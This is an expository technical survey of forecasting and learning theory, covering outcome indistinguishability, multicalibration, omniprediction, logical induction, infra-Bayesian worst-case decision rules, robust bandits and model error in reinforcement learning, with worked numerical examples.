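Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, define the aim for a forecaster p that gives each case i, such as a patient described by a medical file, a probability p(i) that some event happens. Draw a case at random and let o be its real outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Let õ be a simulated outcome, which is 1 with probability p(i). A distinguisher A takes a case and an outcome, and accepts or rejects. The forecaster is outcome indistinguishable, with tolerance ε, if every A in the chosen class satisfies

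| Pr[ A(i, o; p) accepts ] − Pr[ A(i, õ; p) accepts ] | ≤ ε.

The left-hand side is A's advantage. For the alternating sequence, each case is a toss, described by the outcome of the previous toss. The distinguisher that accepts when a toss's outcome differs from the previous one accepts every real outcome and half of the simulated ones, so its advantage is 0.5.

Distinguishers can have four levels of access to the forecaster. Dwork and colleagues illustrate them with a medical board that audits a program for predicting survival:

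1. No access: the board receives a patient's file and an outcome, which is either real or simulated.
2. Sample access: it also receives the program's forecast for that patient.
3. Oracle access: it can ask the program for its forecast on any other patient.
4. Code access: it can read the program itself.

Oracle access helps only if the board chooses its questions after seeing the case. If it asks them all beforehand and keeps t bits of notes, 2^t distinguishers with sample access, one for each possible set of notes, can do the same job.

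A distinguisher's advantage can be small on one case and grow large over many. If the forecast for a fair coin is 0.51, no distinguisher given a single toss has an advantage above 0.01, but one that is given 10,000 tosses and accepts when more than 50.5% land heads has an advantage of about 0.68. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with oracle access, a tolerance of ε/m for single cases guarantees a tolerance of ε for m cases.

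Distinguishers also differ from the tests that an ignorant forecaster can always pass, because an honest expert passes those tests whatever the truth is. A distinguisher's acceptance rate can depend on the truth. For example, it might accept more often when two groups of patients have similar survival rates. The forecaster has to match the acceptance rate in the actual world, so a higher rate is not necessarily better.

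### Groups and forecast values

The two lower levels correspond to conditions that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018 to prevent forecasts from being accurate overall but wrong about particular groups of people. Let p*(i) be the true probability for case i. Multiaccuracy requires that in every group S from a given collection, the average forecast is within α of the average true probability. Multicalibration requires calibration within each group. For every group S and every forecast value v that is common enough there,

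| E[ p*(i) | i in S and p(i) = v ] − v | ≤ α.

If one of the groups is the set of tosses that follow heads, the constant forecast of 0.5 fails both conditions on the alternating sequence, because no toss in that group lands heads.

Multiaccuracy is weaker than multicalibration because errors within a group can cancel. Suppose a forecaster predicts tosses of a fair coin using a complicated rule that assigns heads a probability of 0 on about half the tosses in every simple group and 1 on the rest. The average forecast in each group is about right, but only half of the tosses with a forecast of 1 land heads.

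Any group S defines a distinguisher without access to the forecasts, which accepts when the case is in S and the outcome is 1. Its advantage is the error of the average forecast in S, multiplied by the share of cases in S. Conversely, any distinguisher defines two groups, the cases it accepts with outcome 1 and those it accepts with outcome 0, and its advantage is at most the sum of the errors in the two groups. The same translation works between sample access and multicalibration if the distinguisher also checks the forecast value. Small groups require a much smaller tolerance, because an error of 0.1 in a group with 1% of the cases gives an advantage of only 0.001.

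### Correcting the forecast

Dwork and colleagues give an algorithm that works at every level of access:

1. Forecast 0.5 for every case.
2. Look for a distinguisher A with an advantage above ε. If there is none, stop.
3. Let Δ be A's acceptance rate on real outcomes minus its rate on simulated ones. Let δ(i) be 1 if A accepts case i only with outcome 1, −1 if it accepts only with outcome 0, and 0 if the outcome makes no difference.
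4. Change each forecast p(i) to p(i) + (Δ/2) · δ(i), keep it between 0 and 1, and return to step 2.

For multicalibration, step 2 finds a group and a forecast value where the event's frequency differs from the forecast, and step 4 moves those forecasts towards that frequency.

On the alternating sequence, the distinguisher that compares neighbouring tosses has Δ = 0.5. It accepts heads only after tails and tails only after heads, so the first correction raises the forecast for heads to 0.75 after tails and lowers it to 0.25 after heads. The average squared distance from the true probabilities falls from 0.25 to 0.0625. Each further correction halves the gap between the forecast and the true probability. With ε = 0.05, the algorithm stops after four corrections, when the forecast for heads is about 0.97 after tails and 0.03 after heads.

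After the first correction, the forecasts equal the biases of the coins in the two-coin example. On this sequence, the Bayesian two-coin learner loses an average of 0.837 nats per toss because it puts its weight on whichever coin has fitted the whole record better. The corrected forecaster uses the same two numbers but chooses between them based on the previous toss, and loses an average of 0.288 nats.

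The number of corrections is limited because each one reduces the squared error. From the definitions, Δ equals the average of (p* − p) · δ. A correction therefore reduces the average of (p* − p)² by at least

Δ · E[ (p* − p) · δ ] − (Δ²/4) · E[ δ² ] ≥ Δ² − Δ²/4 = ¾Δ².

Keeping forecasts between 0 and 1 cannot increase the error. Since |Δ| > ε, each correction removes more than ¾ε². The squared error starts at no more than ¼, so there can be at most 1/(3ε²) corrections, or 133 for ε = 0.05. This limit does not depend on how complicated the truth is, and the forecaster needs no hypothesis class.

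If the only distinguisher accepts heads, the algorithm stops immediately on a fair coin, with the correct forecast of 0.5. If ε is 0.05 and the coin lands heads with probability 0.9, the algorithm moves its forecast to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85 and then stops. The algorithm doesn't need a list of hypotheses that includes either bias.

Perdomo and Recht show that defensive forecasting achieves a similar result online if it compares rounds by chosen features of both the situation and the forecast. After T rounds, every distinguisher built from those features has an advantage of at most order 1/√T.

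Suppose the features record only whether the previous toss was heads or tails, and count the first toss as following tails. On the alternating sequence, this forecaster makes only one mistake, predicting heads on the second toss. The simpler defensive rule that repeats the previous outcome matches the overall frequency of heads just as well, but is wrong on every toss after the first.

### How large the forecaster must be

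When distinguishers have no access or only sample access to the forecaster, the final forecaster is small. If every distinguisher is a circuit with at most s logic gates, a forecaster with on the order of s/ε² gates is enough. With oracle access, each correction must include copies of the current forecaster to answer the distinguisher's queries. If a distinguisher makes ten queries, each correction can make the circuit about 21 times as large, so ten corrections can increase its size by a factor of more than 10¹³. In general, the bound on circuit size is exponential in 1/ε² for oracle access and doubly exponential for the most general form of code access.

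Dwork and colleagues give evidence that some such growth is unavoidable. A clique is a set of points in a network that are all linked to one another. Known methods for counting cliques of k points take time that grows as the network's size raised to a power proportional to k. Dwork and colleagues construct a world in which the outcomes encode facts about the numbers of cliques of different sizes. A distinguisher can check an answer about cliques of size j by querying the forecaster about size j − 1, because each clique of size j that includes a given point corresponds to a clique of size j − 1 among that point's neighbours. A forecaster that passes all of these checks must in effect count the largest cliques, although each check is quick.

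If clique counting is as hard as it seems, no forecaster whose running time is a fixed polynomial in the distinguishers' running time and 1/ε can always succeed. A second lower bound relies on a milder assumption, that randomized programs cannot quickly solve every problem that needs only a modest amount of memory. But it applies only to much smaller tolerances and to a world that is hard to simulate. Both bounds extend to code access, since a distinguisher that can read the forecaster's code can also run it. A world can therefore be too hard for a small forecaster to model even when every test is easy to compute, provided the distinguishers can query the forecaster.

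### How much data it needs

The algorithm also has to estimate each distinguisher's advantage from data. For a finite class, the basic method needs a number of cases of order

ln( number of distinguishers / (δε) ) / ε⁴,

where δ is now the probability of failure. With 1,000 distinguishers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 120,000, ignoring constants. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, replace the number of distinguishers with their fat-shattering dimension, an extension of the VC dimension to functions with values between 0 and 1. This can be finite even when the class is infinite.

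If the learner has a class of forecasters that contains the truth, the amount of data it needs depends on both that class and the class of distinguishers. In one example, every forecaster in the class gives the event probability 0 in one half of the cases and is unrestricted in the other half. The task is as hard as learning the unrestricted probabilities in full if the distinguishers examine only that half, and trivial if they examine only the half where the probability is 0. Without the assumption that the class contains the truth, the learner may need far more data. In ordinary PAC learning, by contrast, the VC dimension characterizes the amount of data needed with or without this assumption.

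### One forecast for many losses

Passing the right tests also makes forecasts useful for decisions. A hospital might use the same risk forecast to decide on a cheap scan, worthwhile at a risk of 5%, and on surgery, worthwhile only at 50%. A rule trained to recommend surgery does not determine who should have the scan. An omnipredictor is a forecaster whose probabilities can be used with many loss functions and, for each one, do nearly as well as the best rule in a given class.

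Suppose someone's losses lie between 0 and 1, and they always take the action that would be best if the forecast were true. On simulated outcomes the forecast is true, so their average loss is no higher than that of any rule c in the class. Suppose also that the class contains two distinguishers, one that accepts with probability equal to the person's loss and one that accepts with probability equal to c's loss. If both have an advantage of at most ε, replacing simulated outcomes with real ones changes each average loss by at most ε. On real outcomes, the person's average loss is therefore at most 2ε higher than c's. The argument applies to every loss and rule for which the class contains these distinguishers.

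Researchers introduced omniprediction for random samples in 2022, and Garg and colleagues extended it to arbitrary sequences in 2024. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) treats omniprediction as a special case of a stricter goal, in which the comparison may use a different rule for each action the forecasts led to. Its results for random samples follow from its more general online results.

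Serving many losses at once need not increase regret much. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, give one online algorithm for all losses that do not change too abruptly. Over T rounds, its regret against N hypotheses is within a factor of about √(ln T) of the best possible rate for a single loss, which is of order √(T ln N). For 10,000 rounds, that factor is about 3.

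According to *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026), recent algorithms can handle any finite set of M bounded losses. With N hypotheses and T rounds, their regret is of order √(T ln(NM)), up to logarithmic factors. For 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 rounds, increasing the number of losses from one to a million raises the square root from 263 to 455. The bound does not cover infinitely many losses, and the paper considers whether a single forecaster can serve an infinite class of proper losses. *Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2026) extends the idea to quantile forecasts, such as the rainfall that one day in ten exceeds. When forecasts cover several future dates, it limits the largest regret for any date instead of the average across dates.

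Like other regret bounds, these guarantee little if every rule in the class does badly.

### Prices that no trader can exploit

Similar tests can apply to beliefs about mathematics, where a reasoner may know a program but lack the time to run it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) treats such a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Each day the reasoner posts prices and has to buy or sell at them. A slow deductive process publishes theorems over time, for example, by day n, all those with proofs of at most n characters.

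A trader is a strategy that decides each day what to buy and sell, given the prices so far. Its net worth depends on which sentences are true, so Garrabrant and colleagues calculate it in every world that the published theorems have not yet ruled out by simple logic. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed level but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader computable in polynomial time can exploit.

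Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader has never risked more than $10. By day 100 it is $50 ahead, and its profit keeps growing. A trader can also profit when none of the sentences it holds shares in has been proved. If the theorems show that at least one of two sentences is true, ten shares of each are worth at least $10 in total, and a trader who bought them at 20 and 30 cents paid only $5.

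Suppose a slow program prints 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and each day the reasoner posts a price for the claim that the next digit is 1. If the price is always 50 cents, a trader can buy on odd days and sell on even days, keeping only a few bets open at a time. The trader gains 50 cents on each bet once the digit is proved. A logical inductor's prices must therefore approach one dollar for the odd digits and zero for the even ones, even when the proofs come much later. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for every sequence of theorems that a program can list efficiently.

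The traders' one restriction is that their orders must vary continuously with the prices. A sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Without the restriction, a trader could buy that sentence below 50 cents and sell it otherwise, leaving no price at which the market balances. A continuous trader who buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Smooth calibration avoids a sharp threshold in much the same way.

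With this restriction, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. Their algorithm combines the possible traders, with limited budgets, into a single firm. Each day, it searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing.

The price of every sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The probabilities from a computable prior updated on proved theorems can instead oscillate forever. In the limit, the prices form a consistent probability distribution that gives every theorem probability 1. If no efficient method can predict the distant digits of π, the price of the claim that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 0.1 as n grows.

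None of these guarantees includes a useful bound on how long it takes to hold. Exploitation requires unlimited profit, so changing a market's prices on any finite number of days, even the first billion, does not affect whether it is a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence bounds are poor and call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". Outcome indistinguishability guarantees less, but its tolerance and the number of corrections are explicit.

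### The choice of tests

The guarantee depends entirely on the tests. On a fair coin, the defensive forecaster whose features record only the previous toss is as overconfident as the rule that repeats the previous outcome, yet no distinguisher built from those features can refute it. Adding features of the forecast itself would expose the overconfidence.

Hu and colleagues note that if the class includes every possible test, the largest advantage equals the average distance between the forecasts and the true probabilities. Including every test is therefore no solution, because the learner would still have to find the true probabilities.

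Choosing the tests can also help when data are scarce. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a self-driving car has to recognize obstructions on the road. The lowest overall error it can achieve may be 1%, but all of those errors could involve parked vehicles. Mistakes about fallen leaves would do little harm. Tests for large obstructions direct the learning to the errors that matter, but someone has to know in advance which errors those are.

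If the learner later obtains new information about each case, it can add tests that use this information and continue correcting from its current forecasts. Dwork and colleagues point out that each correction still reduces the squared error, so the learner cannot keep adding useful tests forever.

Finding a test that the forecaster fails is a harder problem. Checking tests one by one is practical only for a short list, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that for a rich collection of groups, the search is as hard as agnostic learning, which can be intractable even for groups with a flat boundary. A small agent's forecasts may therefore fail a simple test that the agent cannot find.

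## Hypotheses that describe the world only in part

Every forecaster described so far has to give a definite probability to each event, including events it cannot predict well. A hypothesis can instead fix some features of the world and leave the rest open. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities may describe fairly well how the robot moves and how objects react to it. People are harder to predict, and their behaviour may depend on what the robot did earlier. A hypothesis can specify the physics and allow for a range of human behaviour. Such a hypothesis claims less than a full model, so it is more likely to be true, and a small agent may have room to store it.

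### Choosing by the worst case

A belief of this kind is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. For a coin, it is an interval of probabilities for heads. The term comes from Levi, and Walley built a general theory of such beliefs. To act on a credal set K, an agent can choose the action a with the highest worst-case expected reward:

max over a of min over p in K of E_p[ r(a, outcome) ]

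Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule in 1989 from axioms about preferences.

Suppose an agent assumes only that the probability of heads is between 0.25 and 0.75, and someone offers it a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $1 on tails. In the worst case, heads has probability 0.25 and the expected reward is 0.25 − 0.75 = −$0.50, so the agent declines. It declines the same bet on tails for the same reason. A Bayesian would never strictly prefer to decline both, because for any single probability of heads, at least one of the bets does not lose money on average.

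When the coin is fair, a ticket that pays $1 on heads is worth 50 cents, but the Bayesian two-coin learner will pay up to 75 cents for it while it believes the probability of heads is 0.75. The cautious agent never pays more than 25 cents. Its interval contains the fair coin even though both endpoints are wrong. Including the probabilities between the endpoints doesn't lower any action's worst-case expected reward, because an average of two distributions never gives an action a lower expected reward than the worse of the two does.

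People often choose in a similar way. In a problem due to Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. As Kosoy (2024) notes in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, people usually value a $100 bet on either colour from the first urn more highly than one on either colour from the second. No single probability explains this, because the two bets on the second urn would then be worth $100 together, the same as the two bets on the first. An interval from 0.5 − t to 0.5 + t does explain it if each bet is valued at its lowest probability, which makes it worth 100 × (0.5 − t) dollars. The rule therefore describes some human choices, though this doesn't show that those choices are wise.

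An agent that follows the rule can gain by randomizing. If it earns $1 for correctly guessing a coin toss, guessing heads guarantees only 25 cents on average, and so does guessing tails. If it chooses its guess by tossing its own fair coin, it gets 50 cents on average, whatever the other coin's bias.

The same device would have protected the losing player in Nachbar's example of Matching Pennies. A player who assumes only that the opponent may do anything, and so tosses a coin each round, wins half the rounds on average if the opponent cannot foresee the tosses. This assumption is true of every opponent, so two such players can both hold a true hypothesis, but neither would exploit an opponent who always shows tails.

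### Keeping track of worlds not observed

Applying the rule takes more care once evidence comes in, because an agent that uses the obvious method of conditioning every distribution in the set on the evidence may abandon a good plan.

Suppose the agent knows that a coin's probability of heads is either 0.25 or 0.75 but puts no weights on the two. It holds a ticket that pays $1 if the first toss lands tails. If the first toss lands heads, it may bet $1 at even odds that the second will also land heads. Before any toss, its plans compare as follows:

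| Plan after a first head | Expected reward at 0.25 | Expected reward at 0.75 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the bet | 0.75 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625 | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Decline the bet | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Accepting is much better, because the bet does well on the coin for which the ticket does badly. But if the first toss lands heads and the agent conditions both distributions in the ordinary way, the bet has a worst-case value of −0.5, so the agent declines it.

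Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel began to publish in 2020, changes the update to avoid this. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe a version for finite problems. A hypothesis is a set of evaluators, each with a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b. An evaluator gives a plan with reward f the value

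λ · E_μ[ f ] + b,

and the agent uses the lowest value that any evaluator in the set gives. In the simplest case, every evaluator starts with λ = 1 and b = 0. After an observation, the agent changes each evaluator in three steps:

1. Keep only the part of μ that agrees with the observation. This multiplies the scale by the probability that μ gave to the observation.
2. Add to b the expected reward from the branches that the observation ruled out.
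3. Shift and rescale all the evaluators together, so that a constant reward of 0 has value 0 and a constant reward of 1 has value 1. This does not change the order of the plans.

In the example, after a first head and before the third step, the 0.25 evaluator has scale 0.25 and offset 0.75, where the offset is the expected value of the ticket. The 0.75 evaluator has scale 0.75 and offset 0.25. Accepting the bet is worth 0.25 × (−0.5) + 0.75 = 0.625 under the first evaluator and 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.625 under the second. Declining still has a worst case of 0.25, so the agent accepts, as it planned.

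The benefit is that later choices agree with the best plan made in advance. With a single evaluator, the offset adds the same amount to every plan, and the method reduces to Bayes' rule. With several evaluators, the agent must keep track of what it would have earned in branches it has left. After the coin lands heads, the ticket is worthless but still affects the agent's choice, which someone who cares only about future rewards may find hard to accept.

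### Learning a partial hypothesis

In these examples, the agent's credal set was given. In a robust bandit problem, the agent has to learn which credal set goes with each action. As Kosoy and Pathak define the problem, a hypothesis h assigns a credal set h(x) of outcome distributions to every action x. The learner knows the class H and the reward function r. An adversary picks a true hypothesis h* from H, which then stays fixed for T rounds. In each round t:

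1. The learner chooses an action x_t.
2. The adversary chooses any distribution P_t in h*(x_t). Its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far.
3. The learner observes an outcome y_t drawn from P_t and receives the reward r(x_t, y_t).

Let v*(x) be the lowest expected reward that any distribution in h*(x) gives to action x, and let V* be the highest value of v*(x) over all actions. The learner's regret is

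R_T = T · V* − E[ Σ r(x_t, y_t) ].

The comparator is an agent that knows h* but not what the adversary will do. This is a weaker standard than the best action or policy in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy defend it by pointing to tasks with many steps per episode, where regret against the best policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with episode length. The adversary represents whatever the hypothesis leaves open and need not be a real opponent. When the environment is less adverse than the worst case, the learner can earn more than T · V*.

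Kosoy illustrates the problem with a city that sets its traffic lights once a day. One road runs from a residential area to the beach, another runs from the same area to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The average number of leisure trips is steady, but the split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights. Each hypothesis specifies the expected total of leisure trips and the expected traffic on the crossing road, but not the split. The city wants to minimize total waiting time. It can get the best worst-case result by timing both intersections alike, since the split then makes no difference. How long each light should stay green depends on the two unknown averages, which the city can learn.

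For problems of this type, Kosoy proved that a learner can keep its regret to order √T, up to logarithmic factors, even with infinitely many actions. The proof assumes that each credal set consists of all the distributions whose expected outcome satisfies certain linear equations, and that these equations depend linearly on a limited number of unknown parameters. The theorem adds little when there are only a few actions, because ordinary bandit algorithms already achieve regret of order √T against the best fixed action, whatever the adversary does.

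Hypotheses expressed as inequalities can be much harder to learn. Kosoy considers a family in which each hypothesis confines the expected outcome to one side of a flat cut through a D-dimensional ball. Her lower bound on regret for this family approaches order T^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is T^0.9 when D = 21. The interval from 0.25 to 0.75 is a pair of inequalities, so the √T theorem does not cover a learner that has to find the right interval for a coin.

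Appel and Kosoy give regret bounds for general classes of partial hypotheses. Their learner keeps an estimate of how the world responds to each action and chooses actions so that, for every hypothesis, it either earns nearly as much as the hypothesis guarantees or gets evidence that separates the hypothesis from the estimate. The bound depends on how well the learner can balance these two aims and on the quality of its estimates.

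For finite classes, the estimates come from a prediction market similar to the one in logical induction. The learner assigns a bettor to each hypothesis, who bets against the current forecast whenever it lies outside the hypothesis's credal set. The learner sets the forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor who kept profiting would end up with more than all the wealth, so the forecasts must on average come close to the credal sets of any true hypothesis. With 1,000 hypotheses, the total squared error is at most 10.6 with 95% probability, however many rounds there are. (The error is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.)

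Another bettor always bets that rewards will be lower than forecast. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7 for some action, the action's true average reward is 0.8, and the forecast stays at 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the hypothesis but too high, and only the pessimistic bettor profits from the error.

In Kosoy's linear setting, this approach reduces the regret's dependence on the number of unknown parameters, Z, from Z² to Z. For tasks with finitely many states and actions, it reduces the regret's growth over T episodes from T^(2/3) to √T, again up to logarithmic factors. But the algorithm is not computationally efficient, which is a serious drawback when partial hypotheses are used because the agent is small.

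### An efficient learner

Kosoy and Pathak give a learner that runs in polynomial time for one special case. Actions and outcomes are points in two balls, the reward is linear in both, and the expected outcome m of action x satisfies a system of linear equations, Cm + Bx + d = 0. The vectors (1, x, m) that satisfy the true equations lie in a flat subspace L. The learner never observes m, only noisy outcomes, so it represents what it knows about L by an ellipsoid of vectors that it treats as possible. The simpler of their two algorithms works as follows:

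1. Divide the T rounds into blocks of n rounds. Start with a ball of radius 1/√n around the origin as the ellipsoid. The vectors (1, x, m) have length at least one, so at first practically no outcome counts as possible for any action.
2. At the start of a block, find for each action x the outcomes m for which (1, x, m) lies in the ellipsoid. If some action has none, choose that action. Otherwise, choose the action whose worst reward over its possible outcomes is highest.
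3. Play this action for the whole block and average the n observed outcomes to get ȳ.
4. If (1, x, ȳ) lies outside the ellipsoid, enlarge the ellipsoid to include it. Otherwise, leave it as it is. Then begin the next block.

Averaging reduces the noise to about 1/√n, so the ellipsoid never extends much farther than 1/√n from L. Its possible outcomes are therefore all consistent with the truth or nearly so, although it may omit some bad ones that the adversary has not used yet. As a result, the learner's estimate of an action's worst case is either optimistic or too low by at most about 1/√n.

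If a block leaves the ellipsoid unchanged, its average outcome is among those the learner thought possible, so its average reward is at least the estimated worst case of the chosen action. Since the learner chose the action with the highest such estimate, this reward is at least V* minus about 1/√n. The total regret over all such blocks is at most of order T/√n.

A block that enlarges the ellipsoid can add regret of up to order n. But each enlargement increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, and the volume is bounded, so only about log n blocks can do this. Ignoring logarithms, the total regret is of order n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is about T^(2/3). For a million rounds, the learner uses 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds, and the bound is of order 10,000. The learner may never discover all of L, but it does not need the directions that the adversary never uses.

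The argument also requires the solutions of the equations to cut through the ball of outcomes instead of barely touching it. Otherwise a small error in the equations could cause a large error in the worst case.

The better algorithm ends a block as soon as the evidence against the current ellipsoid is strong enough, which lowers regret to order √T, or about 1,000 for a million rounds. Kosoy and Pathak disclose that the AI model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement from their notes, and that they drafted the appendix proofs with AI models. The paper appeared only in October 2026, so the result deserves some caution until others have checked it.

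Choosing the action is the hardest step to compute, because it involves a maximum over actions of a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use duality to turn the inner minimum into a maximum. This produces a quadratic problem with nine constraints, regardless of dimension, which an existing algorithm can solve accurately enough in polynomial time.

Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard, such as letting the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, letting the actions form a general polytope, or allowing the equations to include products of the action, the outcome and the unknown parameters. The simplex is a natural case, since its points are the probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes. In all three cases, computing the best action is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which computing the best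 action is easy but learning is still hard. These results concern how the work grows with the size of the problem, so small cases may be manageable, but partial hypotheses do not in general avoid the computational difficulties of agnostic learning.

### A weaker form of realizability

The regret bounds still assume that some hypothesis in the class is true. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, but an agent believes this probability is between 0.25 and 0.75. The agent will pay up to 25 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on tails, though the ticket is worth only 10 cents. Its worst-case guarantee fails because tails is less likely than its hypothesis allows.

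The agent can protect itself by adding the hypothesis that anything may happen, which is always true. Appel and Kosoy point out that an environment can satisfy several hypotheses at once, and that a learner with low regret on all of them earns, on average, at least about as much as the best guarantee from any true hypothesis. A class can therefore combine precise hypotheses with vague ones as a fallback. But if only the vaguest is true, the guaranteed payoff may be no better than that from declining every bet.

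Allowing partial hypotheses improves on ordinary realizability because the agent can be right about one part of the world without modeling everything else. But the agent still has to know which features are stable enough to describe. If the city's residents suddenly make twice as many leisure trips, every hypothesis with a fixed average is false.

### The price of caution

Even a true hypothesis can make an agent too cautious. If an agent judges bets by their worst-case expected payoff and knows only that a coin's probability of heads is between 0.25 and 0.75, it will never pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, because the expected payoff could be as low as 25 cents. If the coin is in fact fair, the agent forgoes an average gain of 20 cents each time it refuses.

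Aryal and colleagues measured this drawback in experiments with small infra-Bayesian agents. As a check, they first gave an agent a single evaluator in four ordinary two-armed bandit problems. Its choices and regret exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent. They also tested a problem where a predictor anticipates the agent's policy. The agent chose the best policy, but it was given the whole set-up in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

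In another test, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities can change arbitrarily from round to round. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses arm 2, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per round. Its regret is at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per round, compared with 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for an agent that always chooses arm 1. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison had a prior concentrated on a single corner of the allowed region, and some of those corners favour arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps choosing arm 2 no matter how often arm 1 does better, because under its hypothesis past rewards carry no information about future ones.

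The most informative experiment allows some learning. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The reported numbers fit a chance of about 1% per pull and runs of 100 rounds. The infra-Bayesian agent puts ordinary probabilities on which arm is better but none on whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents need a prior for the risk too. For agents that always choose the action they value most, the results were:

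| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% prior on risk | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risk | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risk | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

With a 1% prior on risk, a Bayesian expects to lose about 0.1 per pull of the better arm to catastrophes, less than that arm's 0.4 advantage over the other. Every pull without a catastrophe then makes it more confident that the world is safe. Thompson sampling, which chooses actions at random according to the posterior, lowered the median regret only to 595.2. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent gains nothing by avoiding the better arm, and its median regret is about 100 times the Bayesian's.

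The Bayesian agents considered both safe and risky worlds, so their class contained the truth. The experiment tests a very bad prior rather than a missing hypothesis. A Bayesian with a 20% prior on risk would also have avoided the trapped arm once it had identified that arm, since the expected loss from catastrophes would have been about 2 per pull. Aryal and colleagues note that their agents' regret bounds still grow linearly with time, and that the implementation handles only finite outcomes and small hypothesis classes.

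## Models fitted to decisions in reinforcement learning

A partial hypothesis leaves open whatever the agent cannot predict. An agent can also use a complete model that is wrong, as long as the errors do not change its actions. This idea comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that use rewards to learn how to act.

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. In state s, the agent takes an action a, receives a reward, and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A policy specifies how the agent acts in each state. Its value is the expected sum of future rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t and the discount factor γ is below one. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy has a value above 100.

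In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent first fits a model P̂ to recorded transitions, usually by minimizing log loss, which is the same as maximizing likelihood. It then plans by computing the policy with the highest value in that model. If no model in the class is true, the fit tends towards the one closest to the true environment in KL divergence, and the agent plans as if that model were true.

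### How small errors grow

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far a wrong model can misjudge a policy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Let the model's expected rewards be off by at most ε_R, and let its next-state probabilities differ from the true ones by at most ε_T, adding up the absolute differences. Then for every policy and starting state,

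|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ · ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

Half of ε_T is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong states. The lemma multiplies this share by γ/(1 − γ)², which is 9,900 for γ = 0.99. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because the model can err at every step, and the other because a wrong state can affect all later rewards.

Suppose a machine earns 1 per step forever, so it is worth 100. A model that gives it a 0.01% chance per step of breaking down permanently values it at 99.02. The value error of 0.98 is nearly 10,000 times the error in the probability. If the model puts the chance of a breakdown at 1%, the lemma allows an error of 99, but the actual error is 49.75. Lobel and Parr explain that the usual proof lets the model misplace fresh probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than there is. They prove a tighter bound,

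1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)),

and use an example like this machine to show that nobody can improve it. An agent that plans in the wrong model can lose up to twice the bound, because it may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one it chooses.

To predict several steps ahead, the model has to start each prediction from its previous one, so errors grow over time. This is called compounding error. If the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, the real and predicted distributions may overlap by only 90% after 10 steps and 37% after 100. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives compounding error as the reason some methods simulate fewer than about ten steps at a time.

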